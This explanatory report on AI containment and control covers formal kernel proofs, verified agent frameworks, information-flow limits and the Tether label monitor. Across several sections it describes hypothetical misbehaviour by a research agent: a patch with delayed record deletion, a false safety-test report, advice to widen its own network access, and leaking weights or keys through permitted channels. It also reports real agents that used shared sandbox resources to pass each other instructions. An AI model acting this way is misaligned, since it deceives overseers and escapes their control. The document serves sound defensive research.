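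They also want to be sure that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". An isolation proof covers only escape. For the rest, they would stop deploying neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify, and instead use them to discover algorithms. AI would then turn the algorithms into ordinary code with a proof that it complies. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, calls this vericoding: a person writes the specification, and an AI writes both the code and the proof. He reported that AI succeeded in 82 percent of attempts with the programming language Dafny, 44 percent with Rust and 27 percent with Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, success had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. These rates don't measure how often the specification captured what its author wanted.

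Vericoding would also give a contained AI something useful to do. If its only permitted output is code with a proof, the recipient can check the proof without trusting the AI. That would partly restore the advantage of Lampson's bill, which the customer could verify without the vendor's help.

### The helicopter trial

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited seL4 as an example of what people had verified by hand "with gargantuan effort". The clearest practical test of seL4 came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program used Boeing's autonomous helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird. In 2013, DARPA hired professional penetration testers to attack the original version, which Boeing had designed for safety but not security. They gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they liked. In February 2017, attackers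 failed to bring down a later version.

The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motors, and the mission computer communicates with the ground station and handles the camera. The mission computer originally ran one large application on Linux. Boeing's engineers first moved this application, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs its own operating system) on seL4. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that this step added no security by itself, because everything was still in one partition.

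The engineers then split the application into parts and allowed only narrow connections between them. They rewrote the ground-station communications, the cryptography and the mission manager as separate components, mostly in Ivory, a language that rules out many programming errors. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine, which they expected to contain vulnerabilities.

For the new test, the attackers had all the code and documentation and access to all external communication. The organisers also gave them root access (full administrative control) inside the camera's virtual machine, to simulate an attack that had already succeeded there. The attackers could then run any program in that partition, which is the situation the isolation theorems cover.

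Attackers in the camera partition could not get into any other component or affect the safe operation of the aircraft. The worst they could do was send false data to the mission manager, which validated what it received from the camera. According to the developers' analysis, an attacker who took over the networking component could alter or inject packets, but the flight computer would still receive only authorised commands, because the cryptography component checked them.

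The kernel accounts for only part of the large improvement between 2013 and 2017, because the engineers also redesigned the application and rewrote important parts of it. A test with one group of human attackers can't show that no attack exists, but it can expose mistakes in the configuration and interfaces that the proof assumes are correct. The developers saw this as part of the test's purpose. They also acknowledged that the link between their theorems and the security analysis of the whole aircraft remained informal.

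Containment worked here partly because the helicopter could fly safely without relying on the camera. The mission manager needed only to reject bad data. A laboratory has a harder problem with its research agent, because it runs the agent to get its patches and reports.

### Moon and Varshney's theorem

The helicopter's mission manager was a trusted program that decided what to do with messages from an untrusted one. Moon and Varshney prove a theorem about a program in a similar position, the agentic framework. A language model only produces text. The framework turns that text into an action, such as reading a file or calling a tool, and carries it out.

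Their theorem describes each step with four things:

- *s*, the state of the framework before the step
- *a*, the action that the AI requests
- *e*, the boundary event, which is what the framework actually does to the outside world
- *s*′, the state after the step

A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is true if the step is acceptable. When the framework refuses a request, *e* is an event with no effect. If the research agent may read only the folder /work and asks for /vault/weights, a correct framework refuses, and the step satisfies the policy. If a faulty framework opens the file, the resulting read event violates the policy. The policy therefore restricts what the framework does but not what the AI can request.

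Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Their code represents the AI as a procedure with no body that returns a value of type Action. The verifier has no other information about the procedure, so it must prove that the policy holds for every value the procedure could return. Programmers call this havoc semantics. The kernel theorem similarly covers every program.

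The theorem compares two models. The abstract model M describes safe behavior in a form that is easy to reason about, and the implementation model I follows the framework's code more closely. Each has its own version of the policy, Π_M and Π_I. A relation ℛ says which states of the two models correspond, and a relation 𝒬 does the same for events. I refines M if three conditions hold:

- **Start.** The initial states of M and I correspond under ℛ.
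- **Steps.** Whenever I takes a step from a state that corresponds to one in M, M can take a step with the same action. The resulting states correspond under ℛ and the events under 𝒬.
- **Safety.** For every such pair of steps, if M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I.

The theorem assumes that every step of M satisfies Π_M for every possible sequence of actions, and that I refines M. It follows that every step of I satisfies Π_I, no matter which AI chose the actions.

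To prove this, take any AI and any run of I. The first two conditions let us build a matching run of M, step by step, with the same actions. Every step of that run satisfies Π_M by the first assumption, so every step of the original run satisfies Π_I by the safety condition. Dafny checks both assumptions for a particular framework.

The policy is checked one step at a time, so refinement reliably preserves it, although refinement can fail to preserve noninterference. These checks can't compare two runs, so the policy can't require that a permitted message reveal nothing about a secret. If an approved tool accepts free text, an agent that already knows a secret can put pieces of it in that text, and every call will comply unless the policy restricts the text itself.

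The theorem itself covers only events in the model I. A corollary extends it to the running system by showing that if every externally visible effect corresponds to some event in I, then every such effect satisfies Π_I. The corollary assumes that every outside effect of the agent passes through the verified interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity.

They call everything that people must still trust after the proof the trusted base. It consists of:

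- the policy Π_I
- the relations between the two models
- effect exclusivity
- Dafny's verifier and compiler
- the code that converts the AI's raw output into an Action

The AI, its training and its prompts are not on the list. If the refinement proof is wrong, Dafny rejects it. But it can't detect an outside effect that the model omits, or a policy that fails to forbid something it was meant to forbid.

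A kernel proof could establish much of effect exclusivity. The laboratory would put A in one partition and the framework in another, with A's only outgoing channel leading to the framework. The kernel theorems would then rule out any other route that they cover, and Moon and Varshney's theorem would apply to what the framework does with A's requests. This is probably the strongest version of the containment view that existing kinds of proof could support. Moon and Varshney did not build it, but they recommend adding ordinary sandboxes, which they class as only empirically tested, and mention a Linux flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

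### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small framework that represents an agent's work as a graph. Each node performs a task and emits an action that determines which node runs next. The interface they verified has four types of action. Their policy allows the agent to read files only under a chosen workspace folder, call only approved tools, and continue for at most a fixed number of steps.

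People have usually written such models and proofs by hand, which is slow. Moon and Varshney used two of Anthropic's Claude models in a seven-stage pipeline. The stage that derives the safety property receives a description of the interface and a template of properties, but not the code, because an AI that can see the code might write a specification that simply describes what the code does. Moon and Varshney call this restriction an information barrier.

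The specification and proof then had to pass three checks. First, the Dafny code had to parse and type-check within thirty seconds. Second, verification had to fail after most of the invariant the proof depends on was removed. Third, verification had to fail after a language model introduced a plausible mistake into the proof. The last two checks are meant to catch specifications so weak that almost anything satisfies them.

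The pipeline ran four times, with and without the information barrier, on two workflows: one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every path through both workflows passed all three gates, and Dafny proved everything required in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Moon and Varshney also compiled the verified code to Python and tested it with both permitted and forbidden actions. The compiled code recorded only permitted events.

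These figures are encouraging next to the 11 person-years that seL4's first proof took, but the two efforts are hardly comparable because PocketFlow has only about 100 lines of code, while the first verified version of seL4 had more than 8,000. Moon and Varshney say the real engineering test will be interfaces with dozens of action types.

The protection the file rule gives also depends on its exact wording. In the final Dafny lemma, the rule requires each recorded path to satisfy StartsWith(path, workspace_root). The path /work/../vault/weights starts with /work, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads outside the workspace. If StartsWith is an ordinary text comparison and no other code resolves the path first, a framework could satisfy the lemma and still read the forbidden file. Moon and Varshney report no such failure.

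### A rule that was vacuously true

Moon and Varshney found a failure of this general kind in the document workflow. The workflow's sensitive operation adds a document to a list called docs_read, which should happen only if the document is on an approved list. The property template had no field for documents. The closest match was a list of tool calls, with a rule that every call must be on the approved list.

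With the information barrier, the AI represented reading a document as a tool call, so the rule "every tool call is on the approved list" restricted which documents the agent could read, although under a misleading name. Without the barrier, the AI saw from the code that documents and tool calls were different, so it left the list of tool calls empty throughout. The rule was then vacuously true, meaning it held only because there were no tool calls, and no rule restricted which documents the agent could read.

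Both versions passed all three gates. The vacuity gate tested the invariant that supports the whole proof, not each rule separately. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to at least one thing in some state the system can reach. This check would have caught the empty list, but it would not catch a rule that applies to real events and is too weak, as the file rule would be if it only compared text.

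The failure occurred in the comparison runs, not in the intended use of Moon and Varshney's pipeline, but it still matters for the argument that people can trust proofs from an untrusted AI. Dafny checked the proof correctly, but an AI had also helped write the statement that Dafny checked. This case supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that humans should control specifications, with AI assistance. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the same warning about its own work in *The Proof*: formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

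### What "independent of alignment" means

Moon and Varshney's paper *Containment Verification* is subtitled "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment". According to its abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, the framework must enforce its policy "for every possible AI output". The full paper's wording, "every typed action value the AI can emit", is more accurate, because an AI's output also includes the text that people read, and the theorem does not restrict what that text means.

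Moon and Varshney say explicitly that their theorem covers only rules that a program can decide from the requested action, its arguments and the recorded state. Truthfulness, deception and manipulation depend on what an output means, and they leave these content-level properties to other methods. Improving the framework's proof would not change this, for the same reason that the kernel theorem holds whether an agent runs its tests or lies about them.

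The guarantee also depends on how much each action can do. If the interface includes a shell, which runs any command the agent writes, the framework can verify that the agent called an approved tool, but the command could still delete files or open a network connection. Moon and Varshney write that such an interface "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning the agent can do whatever the shell can do. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, which need to run code. Even an action that only runs the project's tests is risky if the agent wrote the tests.

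A kernel proof is less vulnerable here because it already covers any command A runs inside its own partition. A laboratory could therefore give A a shell there and route everything that leaves the partition through a few narrow, typed actions.

Effect exclusivity is hard to separate from the AI's capabilities. Moon and Varshney list direct Python calls, unmediated file or network access, bugs in the runtime or kernel, and hardware faults as outside their theorem. They argue that the match between the specification and the running system is a property of ordinary code, so it does not weaken as models improve. That is true of the match, but an unnoticed gap is more dangerous when the agent is better at finding gaps, which is Tegmark and Omohundro's reason for distrusting systems without proofs. The risk that the theorem's assumptions fail in practice can therefore rise with the agent's capabilities,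 even though the theorem remains valid.

*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) also separates structural integrity, which constraints on the system are meant to enforce, from semantic safety, which it leaves to "the inference layer", where the model runs. The safety of the whole system therefore still depends partly on the model.

"Independent of alignment" is therefore accurate for particular harms, such as copying the weights out of V, but not for an AI system as a whole. Moon and Varshney accept this distinction and describe a verified framework as "not a complete safety solution".

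## The case that harm can pass through permitted outputs

A verified framework limits what an agent can do and a verified kernel limits what it can reach, but neither limits what a person decides to do after reading the agent's report. People who doubt that isolation makes an AI safe start from this fact.

A laboratory runs an agent so that people and machines will act on its outputs. Those people and machines can do things the agent isn't permitted to do, such as merge code, release a model or reconfigure the network. The agent's output can therefore lead them to do something harmful that the agent couldn't do itself, even if the kernel enforces every rule in the policy. An honest mistake in a patch or a report can do the same damage as a hostile agent.

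In the three examples below, the harm depends on a permission that the agent does not have when it sends its output. This differs from an agent misusing access it already has, as when an AI assistant cancelled a stranger's gym booking. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, classes that case as a failure of authorization.

### A patch, a report and a piece of advice

Nobody can use the research agent's patches under the current flow policy, because R may not influence the code store C. To merge a patch, the laboratory must add R → C. It also needs somewhere to run the finished software, so suppose a partition P holds customer records and receives its code from C.

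A sends R a patch that speeds up a search function but also contains code to delete the records on the first day of the next year. R runs the tests, which pass because the date has not arrived, and merges the patch. In January, P deletes the records, although A may have been switched off for months. Integrity still holds, because P has permission to change its own records. Noninterference also holds, because A → R → C → P is a chain of permitted influences and the actions happened in that order.

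Adding R → C also weakens two guarantees of the original policy. A could not influence C before, but now it can through R. A's observations may also now depend on what R does, because A reads C and can see which of its patches R accepted. A hostile agent could use this to learn which kinds of flaw get past the review.

The second harmful output is a false report. Suppose the laboratory asks A to test whether a new model will help with dangerous requests. The model helps in 40 of 1,000 trials, but A reports that it never did. R believes the report and does the damage by using its own permission to publish the model to N. A and R each sent one message through a channel that the policy allows.

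R was harmed in this example by not learning the true test result. A stricter flow policy of the same kind would not have helped, because such a policy can only forbid information from flowing from one partition to another. It cannot require that a true result arrive.

The third output is advice. In its report, A recommends giving itself a direct connection to N so that it can download software libraries without waiting for R. The recommendation is well argued and may be right about the time saved. The reviewer passes it to an administrator, who changes the configuration and restarts the machine. If A then sends private code to the internet, it can do so only because a person outside every partition changed the configuration. The isolation theorem still holds, because it applies to whichever policy the administrator has configured. A never violated the old policy, and the new one permits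 A → N.

The reader can also be another AI. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) describes OpenAI agents that turned the only network service they were allowed to use into a shared message board. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green adds that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache that changed the recipients' behavior.

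### How much code people accept from an AI

These examples matter because people now routinely act on what an AI produces, at least in software development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

The figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, because the attribution misses some of Claude's code and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, including scripts and experimental code.

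In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and not their value. But more lines mean more to review, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. In a retrospective analysis, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that people had missed and that led to past incidents on claude.ai, but it would have missed the rest.

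In the example's terms, part of R is now a model from the same family as A. Some of the merged code is also used to develop later models, so a flaw in it could affect a successor that the original isolation proof did not cover.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and they measure how much of Claude's code the company uses, not how often that code does harm. Anthropic also reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. That could be because the code has improved or because people have become less careful, and the figures don't distinguish between the two.

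### How well an AI can persuade

Code can at least be tested, but the effect of the advice in the third example depends on whether a person finds it convincing. Good experimental evidence now exists on how convincing an AI can be. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then held a text conversation with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either an AI or a human, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. To help the human experts persuade, the researchers offered them cash prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the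 topics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen lay people | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
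| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | two further 4-hour sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment, and the others come from pooled data. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The tool did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

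The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

Hackenburg and colleagues' findings on accuracy matter most for the false safety report. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05.

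Unlike these participants, a code reviewer knows that an AI wrote the report, has relevant expertise and can rerun a test. The AI still had an advantage among people who already knew more about the issue, though it was smaller, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. The researchers also instructed their AI to persuade, whereas a laboratory would instruct its agent to report. The study therefore shows what a model can do when it tries to persuade, but provides little evidence about how often a research agent would try.

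The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and it had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is reassuring about elections, where people have months to change their minds back, but less so about a reviewer, who may need to be convinced only long enough to approve a release.

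### How much an answer can carry

One response is to limit how much information the agent can send. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A 1,000-token answer therefore carries at most about 16,600 bits, or roughly 2 kilobytes. An answer could reach this maximum only if every sequence of tokens were equally likely, so readable prose carries less. The calculation leaves out anything the agent might convey through the timing of its answers.

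| What the agent sends | Bits needed | Smallest output that could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | about 480 million answers of 1,000 tokens |
| A 256-bit cryptographic key | 256 | 16 tokens |
| A false "approve" in place of "reject" | 1 | one token, with room to spare |

A cap of 1,000 tokens a day would make it hopeless to copy the weights through the agent's answers, but it would still let the agent send a key sixty times over and would do little to prevent a false approval.

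A deliberate flaw in code can be just as small. Suppose the code store has ten million lines of up to 80 characters, and the flaw replaces one character with another from a set of 100. Specifying the line takes about 23 bits, the position about 6 and the new character about 7. The total is about 36 bits, which fits into three tokens.

### What a bound on information measures

Noninterference requires that an observer learn nothing about a secret, which rules out many useful programs. A password prompt, for example, reveals something about the password every time it rejects a guess. Quantitative information flow, a theory from security research, measures how much a program reveals, so that a designer can tolerate a small leak.

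Early versions measured the average number of bits by which a program's output reduced the observer's uncertainty. This average can be badly misleading. For example, one program prints a random 64-bit key in full if the key is divisible by eight and otherwise prints "no". Its output carries about 8.2 bits on average. A second program always prints the last nine bits of the key, so it leaks more by this measure. But an observer has a one in eight chance of learning the entire key from the first program, and only a one in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing it after seeing the output of the second.

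A later approach measures the chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Let π(*x*) be the chance that the secret is *x*, and let *p*(*m* | *x*) be the chance that the program sends message *m* when the secret is *x*. Before any message arrives, the observer's best chance is V, the largest value of π(*x*). Afterwards the best chance, averaged over the messages, is:

V′ = Σₘ maxₓ π(*x*) *p*(*m* | *x*)

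Since *p*(*m* | *x*) is never more than 1, each term in the sum is at most V. If there are *N* possible messages, V′ is therefore at most *N* × V. A channel of *b* bits has 2ᵇ possible messages, so it can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 2ᵇ.

This is a strong guarantee about secrets. A one-bit answer can at most double the chance of guessing a 256-bit key, from one in 2²⁵⁶ to one in 2²⁵⁵, and both are negligible. An observer who saw fifteen tokens would still have less than a one percent chance of guessing the key. Like the kernel theorem, the bound holds for every program that could send the messages.

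An isolation proof doesn't cover what people do with the messages an agent is allowed to send. Suppose the laboratory responds to each possible message in a fixed way, and L(*m*) is the loss that follows from its response to *m*. The worst loss the agent can cause is the largest L(*m*) among the messages it may send. Reducing the number of allowed messages lowers this maximum only if it removes the message with the worst consequences. For example, a thousand tokens allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers, but if the laboratory restricts these to "approve" and "reject", the agent can still approve a dangerous model. Allowing only "reject" would prevent that, but the answer would then give the laboratory no information about the model.

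The false report also shows a problem with measuring information by uncertainty. Suppose R thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a patch is safe, and A's false report raises this to 99 percent. R's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits, so by this measure R has gained about 0.92 bits of information. But the patch is unsafe, so the report has made R's belief less accurate. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argue in *Belief in Information Flow* that a measure based on uncertainty is inadequate when the observer may hold incorrect assumptions. Their observer is an attacker trying to learn a secret, whereas here the observer is the reviewer, and the agent benefits from the reviewer's error.

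### Declassification

Security researchers have long known that permitting a flow of information doesn't settle whether a particular release is acceptable. Declassification is their term for deliberately releasing information that the flow policy would otherwise hold back. Sabelfeld and Sands's 2009 survey, *Declassification*, gives the example of an average computed from a secret database of salaries. The average depends on every salary, so plain noninterference forbids publishing it. If a designer makes an exception, someone still has to ensure that the program releases only the average, not the individual salaries.

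Sabelfeld and Sands sorted proposed policies for exceptions to noninterference by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when.

"What" a program may reveal can be defined exactly. Suppose a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even. Let *s*(*n*) be the program's public output when the secret is *n*. The program satisfies the policy if *s*(*m*) = *s*(*n*) whenever *m* and *n* are both odd or both even. Plain noninterference requires the outputs to be equal for every *m* and *n*. "How much" a program may reveal, the subject of quantitative information flow, is a less detailed version of "what" because it counts bits without specifying which facts they convey.

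A policy on "what" information is released can fail without one on "who" controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a rule that lets a shop log at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, he can make several purchases and collect the whole number, and each release complies with the rule. One remedy is robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who can interfere with the system learn no more than one who only watches. The research agent's machine would have trouble meeting this requirement because A writes the text that R may publish, which gives A a large influence over what R releases.

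"Where" policies name the part of the system through which every release must pass. They are usually stated as intransitive noninterference, which seL4's theorem establishes by proving that A can reach N only through R. A kernel proof therefore covers one of the four questions. "When" policies tie a release to time or to another event. For example, a laboratory might let R publish the details of a security flaw only after its customers have installed the fix.

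Even an exact policy can permit more than its author intended. One definition in the survey, delimited release, lets a program reveal only what follows from a list of approved expressions. A policy author might reasonably include the encrypted form of a secret on that list. If no two secrets have the same encrypted form, the definition treats the encrypted form and the secret as equivalent, because both distinguish exactly the same secrets. A program that prints the secret then satisfies the policy. The definition doesn't account for the difficulty of reversing the encryption, which was the reason for encrypting the secret.

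The three harmful outputs mostly concern integrity. The integrity counterpart of declassification is endorsement, the decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. R endorses A's patch by merging it, and endorses the safety report by relying on it to release a model. The same four questions apply, so the laboratory has to decide which kinds of change R may endorse, who makes the decision, at what point in the process, and after which tests.

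A proof can allow an endorsed value to be anything, as Moon and Varshney do with an AI's action. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a version of robust declassification that does this. It can show that the rest of the program protects its secrets whatever value was endorsed, but not that the value deserved endorsement, so an endorsed patch could still be unsafe to merge.

Sabelfeld and Sands also considered adding "why" to their four questions, but decided it was inappropriate at the level of code. The reasons for a release depend on the application and belong to the design work that comes before programming. Whether a patch is good enough to merge similarly depends on the laboratory's purposes. A theory of information flow can identify where someone has to answer that question, but it can't determine the answer.

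### What a narrow, slow channel still prevents

Defenders of isolation can reply that a limit on output is worth having even if it doesn't prevent every harm. Copying the weights out is among the worst things an agent could do, since the laboratory could never get them back. At one 1,000-token answer a minute, sending a terabyte would take more than 900 years. The limit applies to an agent of any ability, because no encoding can put more than 16.6 bits into a token. If A runs on the same model, the limit also protects the copy of the weights in A's own partition, which the vault V cannot protect.

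The reply is right about this, but the limit must apply to everything that leaves, not to each copy of the agent separately. Ten thousand copies that each send one answer a second could export a terabyte in about 13 hours, if someone outside collected the pieces, and a thief might settle for less. The kernel's flow policy does not restrict how much A sends, so the laboratory would also need a small trusted program between A and R to count it. Such a program is much easier to verify than one that judges whether a report is true.

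Other harms also depend on volume. A slow channel makes it impractical to copy a large customer database, hold thousands of conversations at once, or conduct an attack that needs rapid exchanges with its target. It also gives people time to notice that something is wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. For harms that grow with the amount sent, limiting output reduces the possible damage even if nobody can estimate the likelihood of a failure.

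Limiting an AI's output can make it less persuasive without eliminating its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of their AI that had to write at human length and speed. The normal version wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the restricted one wrote 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, which is probably why the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. But the restricted AI kept roughly 70 percent of the normal version's effect and still changed people's minds as much as the best-prepared humans in the study. A laboratory that restricted its agent this much would therefore still be exposed to expert-level persuasion.

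Limiting how much information an AI system can output does little to prevent harms that need only one bad decision, such as leaking a key, introducing a one-character flaw or giving a false approval. Reviewing the output is also harder than in Lampson's example, where the customer could check the bill by calculating it, because a reviewer has no independent answer to compare with most of what a research agent produces.

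Developers also face pressure to widen the channel. A laboratory that wants thousands of patches must let them out, and every restriction on length or speed makes the agent less useful. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. It argues that as agents become able to do the work of a whole team, the benefits lost by not deploying them weigh heavily in favor of adoption. People who set a limit when an agent produced a few patches a day may loosen it once the agent writes most of the code.

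## The case for isolation as one layer, with outputs checked

Isolation is still useful to a laboratory that keeps widening its research agent's channel. If the agent can send output through only two or three known channels, the laboratory can put a checker on each. Without isolation, a checker on the reports would be pointless, because the agent could bypass it by opening a network connection. On this middle view, isolation is valuable mainly because it makes other checks unavoidable, as it did for the censor in Rushby's encryption device.

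A proof shows that code meets its specification, so an attacker can exploit only flaws in the specification or its assumptions. On the middle view, even a perfect proof is therefore one layer of defense among several, which is less than Tegmark and Omohundro hope for.

Developers can now combine isolation with several checks. Some label data, some require a proof with each output, and some use a solver to test a permission policy before it takes effect.

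### Labels that follow data

A laboratory may want finer control than a kernel's flow policy provides, such as letting A publish its status reports but not private files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this by labeling every file and updating the labels as data moves.

Their example transfers easily to the research agent. Suppose the laboratory lets A upload files to a public website. A's partition contains report.txt, with the label Public, and servers.csv, a list of the company's computers, with the label Sensitive. The policy allows A to upload only public files. A then runs three commands:

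| Command | Label on report.txt afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload report.txt | Public | allow |
| Copy servers.csv over report.txt | Sensitive | allow |
| Upload report.txt | Sensitive | deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so a fixed set of permitted commands would either allow both or block both. Tether can treat them differently because the copy changed the label. Copying the list through several temporary files would not help A, since the label follows each copy.

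Tether also keeps a label for the agent itself, which represents the most restricted data that has entered the model's working text. Write *x* ⊔ *y* for the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both *x* and *y*. The main rules are:

- **Read.** When the agent reads a file, the agent's label becomes (agent's label) ⊔ (file's label).
- **Write.** When the agent writes to a file, the file's label becomes (file's label) ⊔ (agent's label).
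- **Copy.** When a command copies a file, the destination's label becomes (source's label) ⊔ (label of the destination's folder). The agent's label stays the same, because the model has not seen the contents.
- **Upload.** No label changes, but the policy uses the labels to decide whether the upload may proceed.

Predicting what a command will do is difficult. A Python script can open any number of files, and its text may not reveal which. Tether therefore runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds any network traffic at a proxy. It translates the record into abstract actions such as "read" and "copy", and a monitor written in the proof language Lean compares them with the policy. If the policy allows all the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards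 both.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that Secret data never leaves the local machine and that Sensitive data goes only to local hosts or the application's own services. The theorem holds for every agent and every sequence of allowed abstract actions, however long.

The translation into abstract actions has no such proof. If it misses an action, the monitor may apply the policy correctly to the wrong labels. Sistla and colleagues looked for such errors using randomly generated file operations and an AI instructed to defeat the monitor. The AI's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions of the software. An early version missed hard links, which give one file a second name, so an agent could change the file under one name and upload it under the other.

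Tether also assumes that the agent cannot alter the monitor or break the operating-system kernel beneath it. A verified kernel could justify part of that assumption. Because Tether uses features of Linux, the laboratory could run Linux inside A's partition and put the network proxy in another partition. An agent that took over Linux could still falsify the labels, but its traffic would have to pass through the proxy.

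### How well the labels worked

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of software work, including some runs in which the agent also had a harmful side task. Among the runs that Tether could trace completely, it blocked all 344 harmful ones and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7 percent. For comparison, they tested the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a language model reviews proposed actions. It caught 91.6 percent of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. Giving the reviewer Tether's policy as text lowered the false alarms to 3.5 percent, but also lowered the share of harmful runs caught to 89.2 percent.

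Sistla and colleagues refined the policy behind the perfect score partly by running it on the benchmarks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. The score also excludes attacks that labels cannot detect. They report that 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other require someone to interpret content, and that no formal monitor can handle these. The research agent's patch with the delayed deletion would be an attack of this kind, because it is a malicious change to a file that the agent has permission to edit.

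Tether judges one run at a time, so it cannot guarantee noninterference either, as Sistla and colleagues acknowledge. Their rules would allow a one-bit leak. Suppose servers.csv records whether the company has been hacked. A runs a script that reads the file, prints nothing, and copies the file over report.txt only if the company has been hacked. A then tries to upload report.txt. Tether blocks the upload if the company has been hacked and allows it otherwise, so anyone watching the website can tell whether there was a hack by whether the report arrives. Each run complies with the policy, and the leak appears only when one compares the two.

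Labels also make an agent less useful over time. Once A has read servers.csv, A's own label becomes Sensitive, and a policy that checks the agent's label will refuse to let it upload even an unrelated public file. This caution is reasonable, because A might write what it remembers into that file, but an agent that reads many files will soon be unable to publish anything. Gregory, Domico and colleagues call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). In their simulations, the loss of usefulness depended heavily on how the agents and tools were connected, with rank correlations of up to 0.96 in absolute value.

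A laboratory can respond by giving sensitive files to a separate agent with few connections, or by declassifying some of the data. A milder form of the same problem caused some of *Tether*'s false alarms. A search through the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, and the monitor has to treat them all as read by the agent. Such searches accounted for 17 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked.

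Labels can protect integrity as well as confidentiality. A file from the internet can carry the label Untrusted, and the policy can stop a command from copying it over a protected program. Some designs apply this idea to instructions. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), agents in a design called multi-CaMeL send each other trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planner does not see the data among its instructions, so text on a malicious web page is less likely to be treated as an instruction.

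For the research agent, such labels would record that a patch came from A and contains no Sensitive data, but they would be the same whether the patch was good or bad.

### A proof that a patch sorts correctly

To tell a good patch from a bad one, the laboratory needs to check what the patch does. It could require A to send a proof with each patch, and use a small program in R to check the proof without trusting A.

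This works best for pure functions, which compute a result from their input and do nothing else. Sorting a list is a standard example. Let *x* be the input list and *y* the output. The specification has two parts:

- **Order.** If *i* < *j*, then *y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ⱼ.
- **Same items.** Every item occurs in *y* exactly as many times as in *x*.

Both parts are necessary. If the laboratory forgot the second, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification, and A could prove that program correct.

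Suppose the laboratory includes both parts, and A sends a new sorting function with a valid proof. The laboratory now knows that the function sorts every list correctly, even if A is hostile. But many functions satisfy the same specification, and A can still choose among them.

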